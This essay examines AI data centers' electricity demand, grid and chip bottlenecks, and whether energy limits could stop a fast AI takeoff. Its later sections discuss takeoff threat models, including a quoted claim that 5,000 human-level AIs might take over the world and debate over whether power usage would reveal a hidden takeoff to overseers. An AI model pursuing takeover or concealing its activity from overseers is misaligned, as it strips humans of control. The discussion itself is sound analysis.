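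In the 2010s, companies moved their computing from small, wasteful server rooms to large, efficient facilities, so demand for digital services could grow with little extra electricity. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI labs already use large, efficient facilities, so they can't save electricity this way.

Developers can also reduce the power a training run needs by spreading the work over more time. A run that lasts twice as long needs half the power to do the same total computation, so longer runs and efficiency gains both slow the growth in power demand.

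In 2024 Epoch AI used this method to forecast the largest training run of 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needed 1,700 watts, including supporting equipment and cooling, for a total of 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, the largest run in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much computation as Llama's. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 6 gigawatts, 200 times as much as Llama's. Epoch AI thought a run of this size was likely to be possible, and that power would probably be the first limit on anything larger, followed by chip production.

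A year later, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the American electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI now expected the length of runs to grow by only 10 to 20% a year, because many already lasted more than 100 days and developers wanted to move on to better methods. With middle values, power grows by 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8-fold a year. The paper's range was 2.2- to 2.9-fold. Over five years, those rates multiply power by 52 and 205, which is why the top of the forecast is four times the bottom.

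### How the forecasts are faring

The size of the largest sites is consistent with both forecasts. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and New Carlisle passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. If the size of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 4 gigawatts around the end of 2027 and 16 gigawatts in 2029. A developer could also combine several sites for one training run. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

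The 2024 forecast of total capacity was much too low. It used utilities' plans and industry projections to estimate how fast US data centers could grow, and put US AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts by 2030. At least half of the world's AI capacity was in the United States at the end of 2025, so 20 more gigawatts of servers would take the country past 30 in 2026. The 2025 white paper called more than 50 gigawatts plausible by 2030. Also in 2025, Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and by July 2026 Ostrovsky thought the figure could reach 100 by 2030.

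Other forecasts have been too high. Brookings cites an estimate that data centers could use nearly 1,050 terawatt-hours in 2026. If consumption grew by another 17%, the 2026 total would be about 570 terawatt-hours.

None of the forecasts for 2030 is based on AI's power use continuing to double every year. Five more doublings from 30 gigawatts would bring the total to 960, four-fifths of the combined capacity of all US power plants. Ostrovsky's forecast of 100 gigawatts requires growth of only about 40% a year after 2025. The IEA's projection is lower still. It has AI using an average of about 44 gigawatts more worldwide, which would require roughly 75 gigawatts of new capacity if sites ran at 60% of their maximum on average.

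Part of the gap comes from the bottlenecks the IEA builds into its figures. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter by a former State Department official who reviewed the agency's 2025 report, notes that the only significant change in 2026 was to the IEA's fastest-growth scenario. The agency lowered it for the next few years because of physical limits on construction.

### What delays a power connection

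Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can take a gigawatt-scale data center from the start of construction to full size in two years or less. A grid connection can take up to five years, and *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

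Before a utility connects a customer that needs hundreds of megawatts, it has to check whether its lines, substations and power plants can handle the extra load at the busiest hour of the year. If they can't, someone has to build more. American utilities have little recent experience with this because demand grew by less than 1% a year for two decades.

It is also unclear which planned data centers will be built. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026), a Chinese report on the *World Energy Outlook*, says that fewer than 100 of them would together need as much power as the United Kingdom uses at its peak. Plans in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build them all. Projects that never go ahead still take up engineers' time and places in the grid connection queue, so the queue overstates demand and delays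 developers who do intend to build.

Power equipment is scarce too. Every large site needs transformers to lower the voltage from transmission lines to a level its equipment can use. The IEA found that supplies of transformers and gas turbines tightened over the past year. Patel said that a large part of Google's $180 billion investment budget for 2026 was going to deposits on turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

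For a while, companies moved into closed steel mills and car factories and reused the power equipment there, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website. The companies' new data centers are too large for that, so companies have to build from scratch and compete for the same skilled workers.

About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel called labor a "humongous constraint" and expected electricians' wages to double or triple again. He thought builders would cope by having Asian factories assemble whole sections of a data center, with power, cooling and networking already connected.

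Local opposition has become another obstacle. On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons.

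The evidence on whether data centers raise electricity bills is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study in which states with growing demand tended to have lower retail prices, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. But in the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices across the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest were 76% higher than a year earlier, and the market's independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers. Voters who blame data centers for higher bills can block a project even if they are wrong about the cause. The developer can go to another town, but may lose its place in the queue for a grid connection and have to start again.

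### What another gigawatt is worth

A gigawatt of computing equipment rents for at least $10 billion a year, while its electricity costs about $0.6 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. As with a single H100, power is worth much more to a company that already owns the chips than to one that still has to buy them.

Such a company has to cover only spare parts, staff and insurance, which cost about $1.3 billion a year at the earlier estimate of 20 cents per GPU-hour. If it still has to buy the chips and put up a building, its costs other than electricity are about $6.4 billion, assuming that 30% of the rent is profit.

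| Billions of dollars per gigawatt-year | Chips already bought | Chips still to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Costs other than electricity | 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Most the company would pay for power | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| The same, per kilowatt-hour | $1.00 | $0.41 |
| Multiple of the usual price | 14 | 6 |

These are upper limits, because no company will pay $1 per kilowatt-hour if it can get power elsewhere for less. Newkirk and colleagues' solar and battery system, at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost about $2.4 billion per gigawatt-year. That is four times the usual bill but still below $3.6 billion, so a company could buy new chips, run them on this system and make a profit. Once built, such a system caps the shadow price at about 27 cents, but building it takes around two years, and until then a company with idle chips might pay far more.

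A shortage of power can severely limit AI compute for a year or two, but the limit need not last a decade. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a developer willing to pay for new power stations could get far more power by planning three to five years ahead.

The shadow price also depends heavily on rents. If a gigawatt rented for $7 billion instead of $10 billion, a company that still had to buy its chips could afford only the usual price for power. The surplus of GPUs that The Information reported in late November 2026 could, by lowering rents, remove much of the incentive to pay for expensive electricity.

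### Evidence that power is the limit

CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, by Maryam Cope, makes the strongest claim. It argues that AI capability now depends on available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, and that power, "not silicon", limits how quickly companies can deploy new compute.

Cope's main evidence from the chip industry is a 2024 presentation in which ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, warned that energy use could limit AI training. But ASML was describing a future risk, so the warning doesn't show that power was already the limit. ASML also benefits if customers worry about energy, because it sells the machines used to make chips more efficient.

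The other CSIS paper has more direct evidence. It reports that the largest cloud companies can't get enough electricity to run the chips they already have. We would expect this if electricity supply were the limit, although we can't tell from the claim how many chips are idle or for how long. The paper also cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which rented truck-mounted gas generators for its Memphis data center instead of waiting for the grid, even though their electricity costs far more per kilowatt-hour than a large power plant's.

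Patel, who thinks power is a manageable problem, also said that CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others had fallen behind schedule on some data centers. He didn't say how many of the delays were due to electricity problems. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion building program, had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026, and Epoch AI projected that it would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029. Six more sites were under construction, so the low 2026 figure may reflect normal building time more than a lack of power.

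Idle chips are probably a poor measure of the power shortage. A company that knows its power connection will be late can delay its chip order or send the chips to another site. The shortage would then reduce the number of chips it buys without leaving many idle.

### On-site generation and spare grid capacity

Several analysts think developers can get around the grid's delays. In a December 2025 essay, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Asked in July 2026 whether American supply would keep up with data centers, Ostrovsky wrote "Probably", mainly because companies that can afford the chips can also afford expensive electricity. His example was xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days using gas turbines.

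Only three companies make the large turbines for combined-cycle plants, the most efficient kind of gas plant, and together they could make about 60 gigawatts of turbines a year. Patel suggested getting around that limit by accepting lower efficiency. Besides these turbines, developers can buy converted aircraft engines, ship engines, truck-style piston engines or fuel cells. SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, and Patel said that data centers had ordered hundreds of gigawatts from them. He expected about half of the data center capacity added toward the end of the decade to have its own power supply.

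A site that relies on its own generators needs more generating capacity than its servers draw. By Patel's figures, 20 gigawatts of servers need about 25 gigawatts once cooling and losses are included. If generators run at 90% of their rating and the operator adds a fifth more capacity as a reserve, the site needs 33 gigawatts of generators.

Companies could still afford the generators. At Patel's high figure of $3,500 per kilowatt, the generators would cost about $4.7 billion for each gigawatt a site uses, including the reserve. According to the table, a company that still has to buy its chips could afford $3 billion a year on top of its usual electricity bill. That extra money would cover the generators in about a year and a half, if fuel and upkeep cost about as much as grid power.

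The IEA found less progress when it used satellites to track data center projects with on-site gas generation, mostly in the United States. Many were still at an early stage. Both could be right, since Patel was counting orders and the IEA was counting construction, but generators on order aren't yet supplying power. The IEA also says that power use in an AI data center can swing sharply within a short time and that gas plants struggle to follow it, so developers need batteries as well.

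Burning gas on site also creates local pollution. Ostrovsky reports that nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply in Memphis neighborhoods near xAI's turbines, which reportedly had no pollution controls. Opponents of later sites can use such cases as a good argument.

The existing grid could supply more electricity than it does. In 2023 American power plants had about 1,200 gigawatts of capacity and produced an average of 477. Much of the difference isn't available on demand, since solar panels produce nothing at night and every plant needs maintenance. But utilities also keep some plants ready for a few very hot or cold days, and those plants aren't needed most of the time.

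Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the grid could serve another 76 gigawatts if data centers reduced their load at peak times enough to cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. If a gigawatt of data center capacity rents for $10 billion a year, this would cost about $25 million per gigawatt annually, which is very little for a connection that arrives years earlier. Ostrovsky notes that data centers would already do this if it were easy, and engineers are still working on the technical problems.

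Patel's estimate is more than twice as high. He thought that adding batteries and rarely used power plants to cover peaks in demand could free 20% of the grid's capacity, or about 200 gigawatts. He conceded that the regulation would not be easy.

Texas shows how fast supply can grow under favorable rules. Peak solar output on its main grid rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, according to Works in Progress. But because solar panels all produce at the same time, the value of power at 1 p.m. fell over roughly the same period from 93% to 39% of its value in the most expensive hour. Further solar growth therefore depends on batteries to move the energy into the evening.

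### Chips, memory and lithography

Patel considers chips the biggest bottleneck because their supply chain is much harder to expand than the power supply. A developer who can't get a turbine can buy a ship engine instead, but a chip designer has few alternatives to TSMC for manufacturing, and TSMC can get the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print a chip's finest patterns only from ASML. Patel expects those machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2030.

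The jump in memory prices supports the view that components were scarce in 2026. Server makers would have had less reason to bid so much for memory if their customers had lacked the electricity to run the finished machines.

Developers pay a much larger premium for chips than for getting power quickly, which also suggests that chips are scarcer than power. At the prices given earlier, a GB200 sells for about $31,000 more than its main chip costs to produce, or about $13 billion more for a gigawatt of GB200s. Choosing generators at $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500 adds only about $2.7 billion for the same gigawatt, including the reserve. The comparison overstates how scarce chips are, because NVIDIA's margin also pays for research and reflects its lack of strong competitors.

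Alec Litowitz, Nick Polson and Vadim Sokolov reach the same conclusion from national totals. According to AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026), they calculated that American AI systems generate around 125 tokens per person per day, while the available energy would allow about 44,500. They infer that hardware deployment was the limit at 2024 levels. Because the gap is more than 350-fold, this conclusion would hold even if the assumptions contained large errors. But the national energy total includes power that data centers can't reach, so the study can't rule out a shortage of connections.

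Patel's optimism about power is also harder to sustain if chip production grows as he expects. He thinks the industry could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade. At the same ratio as before, those chips would need about 330 gigawatts of new generators every year if they all ran on their own supply. That is more than five times what the three big turbine makers can produce, and it would use up the hundreds of gigawatts on order within a year or two. Engines, solar panels and spare grid capacity would have to provide most of the rest. Patel thinks humanity could eventually add a terawatt of power a year, but he gave no timetable.

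Money could run short before chips or power. The IEA warns that the growth of data centers will depend on the returns investors expect. Five large technology companies planned to raise their capital spending by 75% in 2026, from more than $400 billion. If AI startups are subletting servers they don't need, as The Information reported in November, then neither chips nor electricity was limiting those companies.

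### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centers in space, where solar power is nearly constant and they wouldn't have to wait for local permits. So far they have only run small tests. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 in November 2025, and Google announced plans the same month for two test satellites carrying its TPUs.

Musk is the best-known advocate of data centers in orbit, but Patel doesn't expect them to make sense this decade. Free electricity would save 10 to 15% of the cost of a GPU by his higher estimate. Testing the chips on Earth, taking the system apart and launching it might take six months, which is 10% of a five-year life and would cancel most of the saving. About 15% of newly installed Blackwell GPUs also need someone to reseat or replace them. An orbital data center needs the same scarce chips as one on the ground,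 so it wouldn't add to total compute while chips are the limit.

### Different limits in different places

In China, chips are the tighter constraint. Rui Ma, who runs the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI centers in 2025 and said that people everywhere "treated energy availability as a given". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the United States, where Goldman Sachs had warned that the grid could choke the industry's growth. A visitor's impressions are weak evidence about a national grid, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, which found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%.

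Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. American export controls keep the best foreign chips out of China, and Chinese factories can't yet make equivalents in large numbers.

Plentiful power partly makes up for this. If a Chinese chip does half as much work per joule as an American one, a developer can reach the same computing speed with twice the electricity, and Cope expects China to accept such inefficiency. But the developer also needs more chips, so cheap power helps only to the extent that Chinese factories can supply them.

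Conditions vary almost as much within the United States. A developer facing a seven-year wait in Northern Virginia may find gas and looser rules in West Texas. A local shortage therefore often changes where a data center goes and how much its power costs. It reduces the number of chips in use only if the developer can't find another site in time.

The limit may also change from year to year. Litowitz and his coauthors expect power to replace hardware as the main constraint by 2028, when they project that American AI will have 326 terawatt-hours a year available. Patel expects chips to remain the limit until perhaps 2035. Much of the disagreement is about whether suppliers can deliver generators and batteries as quickly as chips. Companies are already ordering generators and batteries for 2028, so the share of on-site power projects that go from order to operation over the next two years should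 show which forecast is closer.

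## Whether energy would stop a fast takeoff

A shortage of grid connections can hold back AI compute for a year or two. Cannell's argument about takeoff depends on a more distant limit, the total electricity the world generates. He made the argument in pieces, in *Brain Efficiency*, and in the comments underneath. Put together, it has four premises:

1. An AI as capable as a person needs about as much computation as a human brain, which takes roughly a kilowatt on GPUs.
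2. GPUs have so little room left to improve that the kilowatt will not shrink by much.
3. The world's power supply grows slowly.
4. An AI far more capable than people needs far more computation than a brain.

If all four are true, machines cannot quickly do far more thinking in total than people do. After reading the essay, one commenter concluded that an intelligence explosion would stall at about a billion brain-equivalents until the AI had greatly expanded the world's power supply. The commenter had previously expected an explosion to go far beyond that. (One brain-equivalent is the computing speed that matches a human brain, which Cannell put at about 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

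### How many AIs the world could power

The world's power plants produce about 3.5 terawatts (3,500 gigawatts) on average. Dividing that by the power each AI needs gives the largest number of AIs that could run at once if all electricity went to them. The table also shows how many could run on 30 gigawatts, the power needed by all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

| Power per AI | Source of the figure | AIs on 30 gigawatts | AIs on all the world's electricity |
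|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kilowatts | Cannell in 2023 | 1.5 million | 175 million |
| 1 kilowatt | *Brain Efficiency* | 30 million | 3.5 billion |
| 10 watts | Future hardware as efficient as the brain | 3 billion | 350 billion |

Cannell's own totals are somewhat higher. He rounded the world's electricity supply up to 5 terawatts, enough for 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each. In *Brain Efficiency* he wrote that the world could support billions of one-kilowatt agents without dramatically increasing power production. That looks optimistic, since two billion of them would use more than half of today's electricity. He also thought brain-like hardware would allow up to a trillion agents, which would need 10 terawatts, almost three times the current supply.

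At one kilowatt per machine, the ceiling is about where Cannell put it. 3.5 billion machines would have a little under half the combined computing speed of the world's roughly 8 billion human brains. But machines can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so they would work about as many hours as 15 billion employees.

The one-kilowatt figure assumes that many copies run together, because a single agent could not run alone on a kilowatt. Cannell estimated that one 2021 GPU calculated as fast as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold a brain-sized network. He therefore assumed 1,000 GPUs running 1,000 copies on a megawatt.

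With newer chips, the smallest possible system still needs about a megawatt, but each copy probably needs much less power. Cannell put the brain's storage at up to 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. Holding that much would take about 430 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, which would draw 1.1 megawatts with everything included. If 4-bit operations are good enough, those GPUs are fast enough to run 15,000 copies, at about 70 watts each. Each copy would also need some memory of its own, which would reduce the number. Even so, the power per copy has probably fallen well below a kilowatt in five years, which weakens the second premise.

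The estimate of the brain's computing speed is uncertain. Cannell started from roughly 200 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, each passing a signal about once every two seconds. He counted each signal as one to ten simple calculations, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A report by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy has a similar middle value but a very wide range, which Cannell blamed on poorly informed estimates. If the brain's true speed is 100 times higher than 10¹⁵, the ceiling of 3.5 billion AIs falls to 35 million, and if it is 100 times lower, the ceiling rises to 350 billion.

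The brain-based estimate can be checked against today's AI models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated that OpenAI alone could generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more compute to run than current models.

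OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If they had a similar share of the power, OpenAI had at most 9 gigawatts. That would allow at most 450 watts for each of the 20 million researchers, or 4.5 kilowatts each if there were only 2 million. Cannell's figure of one kilowatt is between those limits.

Epoch AI also estimated that all the memory shipped through 2027 would be enough to run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones. The number of agents that the same hardware can run therefore depends heavily on the software.

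### The forecast for the early 2030s

Cannell estimated that NVIDIA's GPUs from 2021 added up to about 5 million brain-equivalents. He expected the world's GPUs to overtake the world's brains in about a decade, as NVIDIA's revenue and computation per dollar each rose about thirtyfold. He gave the growth rate as 200% a year, but his ten-year forecast fits a doubling every year, which is 100% growth.

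The forecast is holding up fairly well. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or one brain-equivalent. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 draw about 12 gigawatts, the same as 17 million H100s, not counting cooling and other equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that total AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates the past year's growth at 2.6-fold. At these rates, AI compute would pass 8 billion brain-equivalents in 2031 or 2032.

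Even if chips became 40% more efficient every year, running 8 billion brain-equivalents would take 2.5 terawatts in 2031 or 1.6 terawatts in 2032, about 70% or 45% of the electricity the world generates today. That much power would be hard to find, so compute would almost certainly have to grow more slowly before then. Cannell's ceiling is therefore a realistic limit on the number of chips in the early 2030s, but a fast takeoff could happen well before anyone reaches it.

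### What Byrnes, Kokotajlo and Vaniver replied

Byrnes expected the first human-level AI to use far more energy than the brain, because people are willing to run software on huge banks of GPUs that draw hundreds of kilowatts. Its developers, or the AI itself, could then improve it with better code, more training or more existing chips, without waiting for new chip designs.

Cannell replied that he also thought missing knowledge was the main obstacle. If researchers knew how the brain learns, he wrote, they would already be training human-level AI, because 1,000 GPUs were powerful enough. That concession weakens the case that energy would stop a fast takeoff, because if only knowledge is missing, one discovery could let millions of GPUs that already have electricity run human-level AIs.

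Cannell and Byrnes disagreed about how much better than the brain an AI's software could become. Cannell thought evolution had left little room for improvement, because AI researchers kept arriving at methods similar to the brain's. Byrnes thought evolution had missed any method that didn't suit neurons. For example, an image-recognition method might need far fewer calculations in total but have to do a thousand of them one after another, which computer chips can do fast enough and neurons can't.

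In 2023 Byrnes added that the electricity for an AI using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less than his local minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $1.40 an hour, compared with a US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Even solar power with batteries, at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost $5.40 an hour.

Cannell largely agreed about the cost and replied with his figure of 250 million AIs. Byrnes thought that was far more than enough to be dangerous. He said 5,000 human-level AIs might be able to take over the world, since individual dictators had each taken over large parts of it with a single human brain.

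Kokotajlo also thought the ceiling was much too high to offer any protection, because people would lose any chance of controlling events long before AIs had a billion brains' worth of compute. He objected to measuring intelligence by energy as well. The staff of the rocket company SpaceX eat about as much as an equal number of high school students, he argued, but nobody would call the two groups roughly equivalent.

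Cannell replied that SpaceX's advantage comes from knowledge and training. He agreed that a few large AIs with more experience than any person could outcompete many human-sized ones. That weakens the fourth premise, because an AI could become far more capable by learning more, without using more power.

The commenter who had proposed the billion-brain limit saw another benefit in it, because electricity companies and regulators could see a takeoff that needed a lot of power, so a small project could not overtake everyone in secret. Kokotajlo agreed that nobody can hide a supercomputer from the power company, but he had never thought a secret AI in a basement was likely. A takeoff in a data center already running near full power would also give little warning, because the center's electricity use would hardly change.

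Vaniver objected that people can easily supply machines with more watts. A computer's owner can add a second GPU, whereas a person can't add a second brain. The comparison with birds supported the same objection, since Cannell's reasoning would imply that aviation should have progressed slowly while engineers struggled to match birds' efficiency.

Cannell answered in part that extra GPUs don't make an AI think faster. He argued that a million GPUs would run a million copies of brain-sized AIs at about human speed, but could not run one AI a thousand times as fast, because moving the network's data in and out of memory takes too long. This limits research that has to happen in sequence much more than work that many copies can share, and a takeoff could use both.

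### Getting more from the same power

Software gives another way around the ceiling. The number of AIs that can run at once is:

AIs = power × energy efficiency ÷ computing speed each AI needs

Cannell's argument assumes that each AI needs as much computation per second as a brain. If better software halves that amount, the same power plants can run twice as many AIs.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate varies widely between tests. The paper cites an estimate that the cost of solving one set of math problems fell about 24-fold a year, and another only about threefold.

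The price of AI can fall without saving any electricity, because sellers accept less profit or chips become cheaper. Computation per dollar has improved by about 49% a year, so other causes have to account for the remaining ninefold fall in Epoch AI's figure. Lower profits may be one of them, but the IEA estimates that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, which suggests that most of the fall reflects a real saving in energy.

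If that continued, 30 gigawatts that could run 30 million AIs of a certain ability would run 300 million a year later. Doubling the power supply instead would add only 30 million. Hardware that suits AI agents better also helps. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the number of operations chips could perform grew only 2.6-fold.

These trends measure how quickly an existing ability becomes cheap, so they don't show that an AI can gain new abilities without more compute. Developers often make a cheap model by training it on the output of an expensive one. This method, known as distillation, requires someone to train the expensive model first. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability and took 3% of the compute to train.

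Forethought tried to estimate how far software could improve in total. It assumed that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while learning over a lifetime, and that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, matching the brain would make training 100,000 times as efficient. Better teaching material and better methods than the brain's might multiply that gain by another 10,000 to 10 billion. The middle of the combined range, on a log scale, is a trillionfold improvement.

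The second factor is mostly guesswork, and Cannell would dispute much of it. But the first factor doesn't require AI to beat the brain. If an AI matches human ability while learning 100,000 times less efficiently, it has room to improve even if the brain's efficiency can't be beaten. A more efficient brain would leave the AI more room to catch up. Cannell's own estimate also suggests a large gap, since he thought a language model would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to reach human performance.

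Cannell's argument for a slow takeoff therefore depends on AI becoming as efficient as the brain at about the time it becomes as capable. In a later discussion, he agreed that the main question about a fast takeoff is how much software can still improve, provided that an AI could not easily build molecular machines that compute far more efficiently than brains or current chips.

### Whether better software needs more compute

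Power could still limit software progress indirectly, because researchers test new methods by training models, which takes compute. In 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Even millions of AI researchers would do little to speed up progress if they all had to wait for the same GPUs to run their experiments.

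Economists call AI-driven progress on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion. Whether it happens depends on the returns to research, r. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, software becomes 2^r times as efficient. If AIs do all the research, more efficient software also lets the same hardware run more researchers, so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

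Chan and colleagues calculated how fast this could go if nothing else got in the way. They used estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research, although the uncertainty ranges run from about 0.4 to 3.2. With average values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

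By then software would be 512 times as efficient as at the start and improving more than ten times as fast, with no need for more power.

The estimates of r came from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), which also gives a reason to doubt them. If compute contributes about two-thirds of research output, extra researchers on fixed hardware are only about a third as useful as the estimates suggest. That would lower r to between 0.4 and 0.6, and software progress would slow instead of speeding up.

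The correction matters less if researchers can make up for a lack of compute by choosing experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that extra researchers can largely replace extra compute if small experiments are good enough, but not if experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it also lets developers train more powerful models, and the experiments have to grow to match.

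Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But Ho quotes an OpenAI researcher who said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Other methods, such as training models to reason, would probably have done little for small models.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a formula that economists use for inputs that can only partly replace each other. With equal weights, it is:

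R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, C is compute and L is research labor. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits what the other can do. As L grows without limit, L^ρ falls to zero and R approaches C × 2^(−1/ρ). If ρ is −0.2 and C starts at 1, R approaches 2⁵, or 32. The essay therefore gives a maximum speedup of about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

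A thirtyfold speedup would still fit a year of software progress into 12 days. But the maximum speedup is very sensitive to ρ, ranging from twofold at ρ = −1 to about a thousandfold at ρ = −0.1. In a passage the essay quotes, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly AI research depends on both inputs.

Ho raises a different problem, which is that some software improvements work much better in large models. In one study, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from using a few old ones at larger scale. If so, software progress would depend on training compute as well as experiments, and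 would slow once training runs stopped growing.

That study ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP, so most of the trend is extrapolation. Ho notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily. He guesses that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He expects strong compute bottlenecks, but gives a 15% chance to a roughly 100,000-fold improvement in one year.

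Cunningham and colleagues calculated that AI progress would speed up by itself if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI ability made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The figure is rough but rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also list power among several possible limits on future growth in compute.

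The most recent models don't settle whether energy would stop a fast takeoff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers how AI replaces human researchers but leaves compute bottlenecks to future work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes a middle position, in which software alone delivers more than three years' worth of recent AI progress, but describes its results as partly guesswork.

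A severe compute bottleneck need not come from a shortage of power. The three leading labs used at most 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so they could have more than tripled their supply by renting or buying the rest, without anyone building a power plant. Other delays would remain even with unlimited electricity. Large training runs can take three months or more, and Epoch AI argues that millions of AI researchers may have trouble dividing up their work and combining the results.

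### Which takeoffs a power limit could slow

A takeoff lasting weeks or months would have to rely mainly on machines that already have power. If AI's power capacity doubles every year, it grows by 19% in three months. Chip factories can't respond much faster, so even unlimited free electricity would add little compute in that time. Energy could not stop such a takeoff if better software or a larger share of existing chips was enough to drive it. Otherwise, the takeoff would fail even if power was plentiful.

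Power matters much more if each large gain in ability takes ten times as much compute. If power doubles and chips become 40% more efficient every year, a tenfold increase in compute takes a little over two years. If power stopped growing but chips kept improving at that rate, it would take almost seven years. A shortage could therefore turn a rapid series of advances into a slow one, although the first advance might be enough to put people in danger.

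Better chips would provide more compute from the same power, but only up to the limits of the technology. AI might design them quickly, but manufacturing them and building new data centers takes years. If conventional chips can improve only tenfold, as in Cannell's lower estimate, this kind of takeoff would soon need more electricity. If they can improve 200-fold, as Epoch AI estimates, it could go much further on the same supply.

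Energy would have its largest effect on a takeoff in which AI and robots expand the whole industrial economy. Forethought estimates that AI's energy use could grow about 300,000-fold on Earth. This assumes that AI's share of electricity could grow a hundredfold and that solar power could raise the world's energy supply 3,000-fold. AI's share has risen since the estimate, so some of that hundredfold growth has already happened. Even if robots doubled AI's energy supply every year, a 300,000-fold increase would take 18 years.
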